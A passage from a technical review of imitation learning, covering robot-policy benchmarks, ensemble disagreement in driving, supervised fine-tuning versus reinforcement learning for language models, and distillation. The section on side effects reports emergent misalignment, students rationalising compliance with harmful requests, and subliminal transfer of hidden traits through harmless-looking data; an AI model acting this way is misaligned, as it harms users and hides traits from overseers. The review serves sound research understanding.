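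Policies trained in one room with eight different bottles or computer mice scored above 0.8 on objects not used in training, and those trained with 32 scored above 0.9. New rooms were harder than new objects. The variety of rooms and objects mattered far more than the number of demonstrations, and using all the demonstrations from each training room was hardly better than using half. Performance followed roughly a power law in the number of rooms and objects, so each doubling changed it by about the same proportion.

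The researchers turned this into a procedure for collecting data, for example 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different object in each environment. Four people collected enough data in one afternoon for two more tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. The resulting policies succeeded about 90% of the time across eight new environments with new objects.

Variety helps because it rules out false cues. For example, a policy trained at 32 tables can't rely on the colour of a single table. Similarly, a few drives along roads without grass would have separated Pomerleau's grass rule from the asphalt rule. However, the new rooms in these tests were much like the training rooms, with the same task and the same category of object, and even a policy with a 90% success rate failed one attempt in ten. Error on held-out recordings also often failed to predict how well a policy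 did on the real robot, which agrees with the results on causal confusion.

### Small changes to a simulated table

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers often compare them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Scores there are now close to the maximum. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT and 98.6% for SimVLA.

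Two benchmarks change the scenes used to test robots. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) criticises the standard test for reusing the training tasks with changes too small to notice, and it attributes most scores above 90% to memorised movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies seven things: the camera, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of objects. *RoboSeed* (2026) tests a newer policy, ABot-M0, on the same changes without further training.

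| Policy | Change | Standard LIBERO | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA and π0 | Objects in slightly different places | Above 90% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Different camera position | 97.1% | 56.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Different starting pose | 97.1% | 31.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | All seven kinds together | 97.1% | 69.6% |
| ABot-M0 | All seven kinds together | 96.8% | 80.0% |

The top row and the standard score for OpenVLA-OFT come from the survey. In the same survey, π0.5, the successor to π0, still had a success rate of 38% on one group of tasks after the objects were moved.

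Changes in geometry, such as a different camera position or starting pose, lower success rates the most. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 93% of the time with a new background and 89% with new lighting. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) addresses the weakness to geometric changes by describing each movement relative to what the robot observes, instead of in fixed coordinates. Its policy succeeded 69.7% of the time after camera changes and 66.0% after changes in the starting pose. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the success rate of the GR00T-N1.7 policy fell from 63% to 46% to 29% as the camera moved further, while three levels of change in brightness made almost no difference.

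*How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) describes a policy that looks up the recorded situations most similar to the current one and repeats the movements that followed. It succeeded on 91.7% of LIBERO tasks without any policy training, and its success rate fell less under the LIBERO-Plus changes than that of any other policy evaluated in the paper. Because this policy can only repeat old movements, a small drop on LIBERO-Plus is weak evidence that a policy has worked out what to do in a new situation.

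A failure on a changed scene is clear evidence of a problem, because the designers know exactly what they changed. A success is harder to interpret, because the test covers only the changes its designers thought of, and developers can add those changes to their training data once the benchmark is public. Real rooms also differ in many ways at once.

### Several models score every driving plan

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, tested whether an ensemble copes better with unfamiliar roads. They used CARLA, a driving simulator with several towns. Two earlier methods, trained in one town, had completed almost all of a standard CARLA test in another, but the second town had no new kinds of road. Filos and colleagues trained every method on recordings of CARLA's autopilot in the first town, then tested each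 method on roundabouts, hills, unusually angled turns and a busy town.

Each member of their ensemble trains on its own random sample of the recordings. It learns to estimate how likely the demonstrator would be to follow a given path over the next few seconds. At every moment, the system searches for a path that leads towards the destination and has a high combined score. Filos and colleagues compared four ways to get that score:

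- use a single model
- take the highest score that any model gives
- average the logarithms of the scores
- take the lowest score that any model gives

Averaging logarithms is a much more cautious rule than averaging probabilities. Suppose three models give two plans these probabilities:

| | The three models | Ordinary average | Average of logarithms, converted back | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
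| Plan A | 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| Plan B | 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Plan A has the higher ordinary average, although one model gives it a probability near zero. Plan B scores higher on both the average of logarithms and the lowest score. So Filos and colleagues compared two cautious rules and didn't test the ordinary averaging that a Bayesian imitator uses.

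The next table gives the share of runs in which the car reached its destination without breaking a traffic rule or having an accident.

| Scene | Runs | Single model | Highest score | Average of logarithms | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 70 | 74.3% | 68.6% | 84.3% | 87.1% |
| Busy town | 110 | 47.1% | 50.9% | 64.5% | 62.7% |
| Hills | 40 | 70.0% | 75.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
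| Roundabouts | 50 | 20.0% | 6.0% | 38.0% | 42.0% |

The success rates work out to 186 of 270 runs for the lowest score, 188 for the average of logarithms, about 142 for the single model and 137 for the highest score. Caution clearly helped in these tests, but the results give no reason to prefer one of the two cautious rules, the lowest score and the average of logarithms, to the other. Their largest difference was four runs out of 40, on the hills. The lowest score had fewer infractions per kilometre everywhere except on the hills, but the margins of error were large.

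Every method failed in most of its runs at roundabouts. The best rule failed in 58% of them, though these runs covered only five routes, with ten attempts at each. Better perception would probably not have been enough to solve the problem. One comparison method, which received the simulator's exact record of the scene instead of sensor data, succeeded in 65% of runs in the busy town but in none at the roundabouts.

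The system that Filos and colleagues built rates each plan by the lowest score that any of its models gives it. Unlike the minimum rule of Cohen and colleagues, this method never leads to a query. Even when the models disagree about everything, the system picks the plan with the highest rating, however bad that plan is. It also needs a good plan to be among the options it considers. When Filos and colleagues replaced the search with a choice among 64 typical paths from the recordings, the system ran about 20 times faster and performed just as well on familiar roads, but the stored paths were no use on unfamiliar ones.

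Filos and colleagues then tested whether disagreement among the models could warn of a crash. They measured disagreement as the variance of the models' logarithmic scores for the chosen plan. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and checked the measure four seconds beforehand, a window based on studies of drivers' reaction times. The ensemble's disagreement was a useful warning, but the single model's score for its own plan was not. Because every scene ended in a crash, the test didn't measure how often disagreement would cause false alarms on safe drives.

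In an extended version, the car queries the demonstrator whenever disagreement within the ensemble passes a threshold, and it learns from the answer. On the scenes where the ensemble had done worst, the car succeeded more often as it received more answers. In some examples, the car detects an unfamiliar road but can't handle it without help. Filos and colleagues warn that this kind of learning needs many answers and can make a network forget what it learned before. Engineers also have to set the threshold on a validation set, and a threshold that suits one kind of new situation may not suit another.

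### Deciding who drives during training

Checking for disagreement among an ensemble's members can also make training safer. DAgger lets poor early imitators act, which is dangerous with a real vehicle. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) lets an ensemble act at a given step only if its members' actions vary by less than a set amount (the doubt rule) and their average is close to the demonstrator's action (the discrepancy rule). Otherwise the demonstrator acts. The demonstrator chooses an action at every step, even when the ensemble acts. *CubeDAgger* (2025) points out that this avoids a delay while a person decides what to do.

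Menda and colleagues compared the rules on a simulated pendulum with an ensemble of ten small networks. They adjusted both rules so that each let the ensemble act in the same share of all possible states. The doubt rule let it act in states close to those that the demonstrator had labelled. The discrepancy rule let it act wherever its action happened to match the demonstrator's, and those states were scattered across the whole range, including some dangerous ones. A match in one state is weak evidence of what the ensemble will do a moment later.

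The doubt rule also did better on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. It produced a better imitator for the same loss of performance while the imitator and demonstrator shared control. Using both rules together always improved performance under shared control, but improved the final imitator only slightly and at only one setting. HalfCheetah has no clear definition of a dangerous state, so Menda and colleagues used the score as a stand-in for safety.

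Their method assumes that demonstrators avoid danger, so that unfamiliar states are usually the risky ones. They recognise that this fails where the demonstrator must constantly pass close to a hazard. For example, a robot that carries trays through a narrow doorway will have hundreds of recordings of the doorway, so its ensemble's predictions will agree there, even though an error of a few centimetres would cause a collision.

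Brantley and colleagues (2020) let an imitator practise in the environment and penalise it wherever the members of an ensemble trained on the demonstrations disagree. The imitator learns to stay in situations that the demonstrations cover, or to return to them, and the demonstrator doesn't have to answer any queries. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) adapts the method to simulated control from camera images. A penalty like this can teach a car not to drift towards the verge, but it can't teach the car what to do at an unfamiliar bridge.

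The computation an ensemble needs grows in proportion to its number of members. This hardly matters for the HalfCheetah networks, which have five layers of 16 artificial neurons each. But the version of ABot-M0 in *RoboSeed* contains a language model with about 4 billion parameters, and a robot that consulted five copies would need five times the computation for every movement. Results from tiny networks may also not carry over to ensembles of such large models, because the members would usually start from the same pretrained language model and so share more mistakes.

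### When the models agree and are all wrong

Disagreement within an ensemble can't reveal a mistake that all its members make, and the imitation gap produces such mistakes. Suppose engineers train ten imitators on Poisoned Doors. Each learns to open each of the three unlocked doors with probability 1/3, so all ten agree. Averaging them changes nothing, and the minimum rule leaves no probability for a query. The ensemble would keep losing 2/3 per game on average.

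Causal confusion can have the same effect. If ten imitators see the dashboard, they may all learn to brake when the brake light is on, because that's the easiest way to predict braking in the recordings. With a pedestrian ahead and the light off, they would agree not to brake. Giving each imitator a different random sample of the recordings, as Filos and colleagues did, wouldn't prevent this, since the light is in every sample. Hiding different features from different imitators, as de Haan and colleagues did, would force some of them to find another cue. Those imitators would brake for the pedestrian and so disagree with the rest of the ensemble.

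Memorised movements are another likely source of false agreement. If several robot policies learned to reach where the cup always stood, they may all reach there after somebody moves it. Grachev and colleagues found that the actions of nine publicly available policies stay close to the demonstrations, which makes this plausible. However, such policies can still differ from one another in a changed scene.

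LIBERO-Plus gives a rough idea of how often different policies fail on the same tasks. According to *See What Matters* (2026), the benchmark's designers ran four leading models on every task and sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels by how many models succeeded. Since the number of successes can range from zero to four, the hardest level presumably contains tasks that all four models failed, where no rule for choosing among or combining them could have helped.

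On other tasks, policies with similar overall scores fail in different places. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares pairs of policies on the same 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. In one pair, the new policy solved 31 changed-camera tasks that the older one failed, and the older policy solved 28 that the new one failed. Each policy had only one attempt per task, so some of these differences are due to luck. A system that always followed whichever policy would succeed would have solved more tasks than either. The two policies must have acted differently at some point in each of these 59 tasks, so a robot that ran both could have used the disagreement as a warning. But with only two policies and no demonstrator to ask, it could not have known which one to follow.

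## Experiments with language models that imitate reasoning

Failures of imitation are harder to see in a language model than in a robot arm that reaches for where a cup used to stand, because the model may produce a fluent solution by working the problem out or by copying how solutions usually look. Researchers have tried to distinguish the two by training models on written reasoning and then changing the problems.

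### Training on worked solutions

Developers start with a base model that has learned to predict ordinary text. They collect questions and get step-by-step solutions, known as chains of thought, from people or from a stronger model called the teacher. They often keep only the solutions with a correct final answer. Then they train the base model, now the student, to predict these solutions token by token. This training is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Wyeth's plan for copying a person and her advisor would use this kind of training.

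SFT is behaviour cloning applied to text, with the usual logarithmic penalty summed over all the tokens of a solution. Every token counts equally, whether it is part of a stock phrase or the result of a multiplication. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, of which only 20 are the results of calculations. Before training, the student gives each ordinary token a probability of 0.6 and each result a probability of 0.1, so the penalty is about 547. If training raises the probability of each ordinary token to 0.9 and leaves the results at 0.1, the penalty falls by nearly three quarters, to about 149, even though the student is no better at arithmetic.

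### ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

In 2023, many developers hoped that training free models to imitate ChatGPT would cheaply give them its abilities. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. Crowd workers who didn't know which model had written which answer rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

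Tests of knowledge gave a different picture. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

| Student | No imitation | Broad ChatGPT conversations | ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. Broad imitation made the students worse, while about 6,000 examples close to the test closed much of the gap. (The test counts only exact matches, so longer and chattier answers may explain part of the drop.)

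The imitators picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% after. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one learning algorithm improves on another, the best imitator wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

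Gudibande and colleagues think that fine-tuning mostly draws out knowledge the base model already has. If ChatGPT's answer contains a fact that LLaMA hasn't learned, training on that answer can only teach LLaMA to produce something that sounds like a fact. This is the imitation gap from the Poisoned Doors game, where the imitator learned to guess because it lacked the demonstrator's information about which door was safe. Consistent with this explanation, a larger base model helped far more than extra imitation data.

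These students were weak by current standards, and they copied chat answers rather than long worked solutions. The finding about style and knowledge is a reason to test imitators carefully, but it doesn't show how well they can learn to reason.

### Rotating and shifting letters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on an artificial task so that they would know exactly what the training data contained. The model receives a short string of letters and the labels of two operations. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model writes the result of the first operation as its reasoning, then gives the final answer.

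Zhao and colleagues changed the task, the length or the format, and counted a response as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were exactly right. They also fine-tuned two existing models on the same data.

| Test | Trained from scratch | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same operations as in training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of familiar operations | 0.01% | 8.52% | 0.01% |
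| One familiar and one new operation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only new operations | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One operation instead of two | | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations instead of two | | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% noise in the query | | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| 30% noise in the query | | 1.1% | 0.2% |

A model trained from scratch on four-letter strings also scored 0% on strings of three or five letters. When given five letters, it tended to answer with four. The noise test is harder to interpret because deleting or replacing a letter also removes information.

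The errors show that the models had learned to repeat the operations from their training examples in the same order. One model trained only on "rotate, then shift" was told to rotate the string HUSP twice. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first rotation. A second rotation would have restored HUSP, but the model shifted instead and answered HFCU. Models trained on "rotate, then shift" and tested on "shift, then rotate" got every intermediate string wrong but every final answer right, because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result.

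Even the 0.01% in the table was a coincidence. Rotating and shifting have the same effect on strings such as ANAN, so a model that uses the wrong operation still gets the right answer. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings (about 0.006%) have this property.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Their experiment strongly supports a narrower claim. When every training example was a rotation followed by a shift, the labels weren't needed to predict the output, so "follow the labels" and "always rotate, then shift" had the same training error, like Pomerleau's asphalt and grass rules. When the training data contained three of the four combinations, the labels were needed, but no example had one shift followed by another.

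The failure was also easy to repair. The model could generally handle new combinations once they made up about 15 in every 100,000 training examples. Zhao and colleagues see this as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar cases. The easy repair could equally mean that the model already had nearly all of the needed skill and lacked only evidence that the labels mattered.

They also prove a bound for a loss between 0 and B:

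$$R_{\text{test}} \ \le\ \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

R is the average loss, n is the number of training examples, and Δ is the total variation distance between training and test data. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. It allows errors to grow with Δ but doesn't show that they must. For an entirely new combination, Δ is 1, so the bound is at least 2B, even though the loss can't exceed B. The proof also uses a formula for a model fixed in advance, but a trained model depends on the training examples.

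### Do the letter puzzles represent large models?

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern at every model size they tested, from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. Larger models learned new combinations from fewer examples, but without any examples they failed just as completely as smaller ones. This weakens the objection that small models trained from scratch on letter puzzles lack the general knowledge that might help a large model with an unfamiliar problem. The results for LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which had been trained on a great deal of ordinary text, weaken it further.

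They don't remove it, however. The fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about three million examples of one puzzle, which could easily have overridden more general habits. The printed queries also contain only letters and labels, so the model could learn what a label meant only from the examples. Asking Qwen3-14B in plain English to rotate a word twice would test something else. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles lack the richness of natural language, and that nobody outside the companies can measure how far a test question is from a commercial model's training data.

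There is therefore good evidence that heavy training on a narrow set of solutions produces a narrow skill, even in a model with 14 billion parameters. This evidence is much less informative about large models trained on many kinds of problems.

### Imitation against reinforcement learning

The main alternative to copying solutions is reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts. In GRPO, a common version, the student writes several solutions to each question, and a program checks the final answers. Each solution gets a score equal to its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, those two score about 1.73 and the other six about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in high-scoring solutions more probable. The student learns only from its own attempts and is never shown a worked solution.

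*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use directions such as "left". The prompt stated the current rule every time. In two further tests, the rules stayed the same, but the cards changed from black suits to red in one, and the routes moved from New York to other cities in the other.

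| Test | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, red suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation from images, other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

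With the same amount of computation, RL raised every score and imitation lowered them all, but RL's gains on new card values were small. The figures for new directions are also per-step accuracies. At 91.8% per step, a ten-step route would succeed only about 43% of the time if errors were independent.

RL still needed some imitation first in this experiment. The "before" column shows a model that had already gone through a little SFT. Without that SFT, every RL run on the text version of the card game failed, because the base model's output was so rambling that the program couldn't find an answer to check. Too much SFT was also harmful, since when Chu and colleagues started RL from a heavily fine-tuned model, it never recovered its performance under the new rule.

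For the card images, the researchers suspect that SFT fitted the many reasoning tokens and neglected the few that identify the cards. This is consistent with how the penalty is calculated, but they left testing it to later work.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether skill in mathematics carries over to other subjects. Among more than 20 published models, those trained with RL consistently transferred better than those trained with SFT. Because the published models differed in many other ways, the researchers also trained Qwen3-14B-Base both ways on the same maths problems. The SFT model was trained to imitate solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, while the RL model received only a reward for correct answers.

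| Average score | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and code | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper lists an average of 60.0 for reinforcement learning (RL) on other reasoning tasks, but RL's four scores average 51.0. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improved other reasoning on average, although its score for writing code fell from 29.7 to 21.9. SFT's largest losses were on tasks that need little reasoning.

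Huan and colleagues found that RL changed the model's token probabilities much less than SFT did. On maths problems, RL mainly affected logical words such as "but" and "so", while SFT also shifted many words unrelated to the task. This offers an explanation for Chu and colleagues' results. Their RL model also trained under a single rule, so one-sided data can't be the whole reason SFT failed. A method that starts from the model's own attempts may disturb less of what the model could already do.

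### Longer training and more varied data

Several later papers dispute the idea that imitation only memorises. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes many failures to training examples that all use the same instructions, which a student can ignore without raising its training error. Students trained with varied instructions followed new ones correctly, and adding written reasoning to the training examples improved results on harder problems. Combining the two matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's tests, which included a box-pushing puzzle and arithmetic with cards.

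Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that many earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 long maths solutions from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, maths had improved but other skills had gained little or got worse, as Huan and colleagues had reported. After eight passes, most of those skills had risen above the base model's level. The model's solutions first became very long, with much fruitless exploration, and then got shorter as accuracy improved.

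Repetition mattered more than the number of different examples. With the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 solutions gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. Eight passes through all 20,000, with larger batches, gave 63.3%. Training for too long can also lower scores. With 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate, even maths scores fell.

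The choice of solutions made a large difference too:

| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | Competition maths (AIME24) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Long maths reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
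| Lower-quality maths solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Long reasoning about an arithmetic game | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The last row is the most surprising. The students trained only on Countdown, a game about combining numbers to reach a target, yet they improved at science and programming. Ren and colleagues suggest that the students learned procedures that are useful in any subject, such as checking a result or going back after a dead end.

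Weaker base models gained little from the same data, sometimes even in maths, and mostly learned to write at length. This agrees with Gudibande and colleagues' view that the base model limits how much a student can gain from imitation. It also suggests that today's larger models may learn more from imitation than these experiments show, although Ren and colleagues' largest student has only 27 billion parameters.

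Differences between test set-ups make the papers hard to compare. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise invented content. After SFT, scores on it fell from 35.7 to 2.3 in Huan and colleagues' experiment but rose from 54.7 to 72.8 in Ren and colleagues'. Both experiments trained Qwen3-14B-Base to imitate Qwen3-32B. The length of training may explain part of this difference, but the same base model's scores already differed by 19 points before SFT.

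Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, object that earlier comparisons gave RL more data. Their RL run wrote eight solutions per question, while the usual SFT student saw one. On Qwen2.5-7B, RL on maths raised the average score for general reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one solution per question did worse than that. They then increased the SFT data in stages:

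- With as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000, SFT came close to RL.
- With as many solutions in total, about 138,000, SFT did about as well as RL. Some 98,000 of these had wrong final answers.
- With the same total, but 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, SFT did better than RL.

The researchers attribute the gain to unusual ways of solving problems. A larger collection contains more of them, and the students used them more often on new kinds of question.

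The result shows that imitation can pass on what a model learned through RL, but it doesn't show that RL is unnecessary, because nine tenths of the best data came from a copy of the student that had already been trained with RL. That copy's solutions read much like the student's own, so training on them disrupts the student less. With one solution per question, they worked better than solutions from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model.

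Some of the measured differences may come from how the models formatted their answers. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions offer ten options, a student trained only on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%, while the RL model scored 45.7%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the student probably failed to present its answers as the test required.

For models that read images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also traces RL's advantage to the data and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap. The claim that imitation memorises therefore holds when training is short and the examples are uniform, but not in general.

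### Wrong steps in the right order

If students learn procedures, errors in the demonstrations should do little harm as long as the procedures are sound. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested this by damaging long solutions. Training on solutions with wrong answers, or with words typical of reasoning removed, had little effect on the student. The structure of the solution, meaning how the steps follow from and return to one another, was critical. Hou and colleagues' finding that 98,000 wrong solutions helped their students is also consistent with students learning procedures.

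Copying the form of reasoning can sometimes improve a model's answers. Gudibande and colleagues' student models copied lists and a confident tone, which don't help anyone find an answer. Checking a result is also part of a solution's form, but a student that really checks, rather than writing "let me check" and repeating the wrong number, will correct some of its mistakes. It can do so only if the base model knows enough to recognise them.

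An imitator's habits may therefore carry over to a new situation further than its knowledge does. A model trained to imitate maths solutions might check its work on a legal question and still not know the law. The checking would also make its wrong answer look more reliable.

### Correcting the student's own attempts

*Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) explains that in ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the student trains only on the teacher's text but later continues its own, so it may reach states it never saw in training. DAgger dealt with the same problem in kart racing by having the expert label the situations the imitator reached.

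The equivalent for language models is on-policy distillation. The student writes a solution, and the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at every point in that solution. Training reduces the KL divergence of the student from the teacher at each point. For example, if the student writes "7" where it gave this token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.06, training makes "7" less likely after that text. In the version that *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studies, each token becomes more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely otherwise. The student therefore gets a correction at every token, whereas RL with a checking program gives it one score for the whole solution.

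Developers who can see the teacher's text but not its probabilities need another way to correct the student. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how to derive feedback on the student's attempts from the teacher's written answers.

Reports so far mostly favour the method. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) cites earlier work in which it was faster and more effective than training on the teacher's solutions. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), where a model acts as its own teacher with the help of extra feedback, reports that training on the teacher's text did substantially worse than training on the student's. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) makes the cleanest comparison because it uses the same teacher, student and penalty in both conditions and changes only which model writes the text.

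But the teacher's advice can be wrong for the student. A strong teacher may prefer an elegant method that the student can't carry out, even though a longer one would have worked. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) therefore gives the teacher's choices more weight when they raise the student's chance of success. It reports better results than ordinary distillation and RL on maths, programming and medical questions. Weihs and colleagues addressed the imitation gap in a similar way, by having the student imitate only where imitation works.

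Like DAgger, on-policy distillation corrects only mistakes the student makes during training, and it relies on the teacher to give sensible feedback on partial solutions that the teacher would never have written.

*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) distinguishes two ways a student model may fail on questions unlike those in training. It may lose some of the base model's skill on them, or it may keep all of that skill but not inherit the teacher's gains. A test that only measures lost skill would miss the second failure.

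Developers also use the method to merge several teachers into one student. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* describes the usual arrangement, in which each question goes to the teacher for its subject, such as maths or programming. The student learns skills from all the teachers, but their judgement is not combined, because only one teacher advises on each question and the student gets no information about where the others would have disagreed.

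### Side effects of narrow imitation

Training on one subject can change a model's behaviour in others. After Ren and colleagues trained student models on maths, the models complied with more harmful requests. Some justified complying in their reasoning, for example by concluding that the request was for educational purposes. Safety fell much more when the training examples included long reasoning than when they didn't, although both sets covered the same maths problems. Gudibande and colleagues had found the opposite effect with ChatGPT as the teacher, where the student models became less toxic because they also copied its tendency to refuse.

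Betley and colleagues reported a more extreme case in 2025, which they called emergent misalignment. As *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts, they fine-tuned a model to write computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society that were unrelated to code. A model with emergent misalignment differs from a jailbroken one because it may still refuse a directly harmful request.

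Later experiments produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. It appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, so it isn't peculiar to one company's training. It also appeared when researchers trained only a tiny add-on to the model and left the original weights unchanged.

Training examples don't determine how broadly a model should apply what it learns from them. A set of bad medical answers fits "give bad medical advice" and "give bad advice" equally well, and a model trained on it may learn the broader rule. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a training method that would fit the narrow data just as well and do less harm elsewhere. They varied the learning schedule for one such data set and found no strong example of such a method.

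The fine-tuning also harmed answers to some questions much more than others. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards, so the damage depends on the base model as well as the training examples.

A person who read the training data in emergent misalignment would notice the bad advice, but would see no sign of the trait in the data used for subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They then train a student model on those numbers. The student sometimes acquires the trait anyway. It names the cat as its favourite animal and may even use cat puns.

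Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B. Another group found it in a small Gemma model. Cloud and colleagues did not see it when the teacher and student had different base models. This suggests the numbers carry a pattern that only a closely related model picks up, rather than a message any reader could decode.

The 2026 paper disputes how general the effect is. As its title indicates, it attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. If this is right, developers should be able to avoid the effect by training all the weights. This explanation is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. Developers can't avoid emergent misalignment the same way, since it also appears when they train the whole model.

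Until the dispute is settled, developers can't assume that a teacher's data is harmless because it looks harmless. They might remove every sentence about cats and still pass the trait on. If Cloud and colleagues' result about base models holds up, developers who distil several advisors from one teacher have a reason to start each from a different base model, so that a hidden trait doesn't reach them all.

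## Experiments with panels of language models

Suppose three language models answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong 10% of the time, and a user follows the majority. If the models err independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Now suppose half of each model's errors have a shared cause, such as a false claim that appears all over the web. All three are then wrong together 5% of the time. In the remaining cases, each model errs independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its overall error rate at 10%. The majority is now wrong about 5.8% of the time.

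| Number of models | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

If the shared cause affects every new model too, no number of models brings the error rate below 5%.

Acting only on unanimous answers doesn't prevent errors that share a cause. Three unanimous models would be wrong about once in 730 times if their errors were independent, but about once in 17 times with the shared cause. The shared cause also makes the panel look more reliable, because the three models disagree on only 14% of questions instead of 27%.

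### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap with answers from two public leaderboards. One, on the website Hugging Face, had 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option. They left out the other questions because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right.

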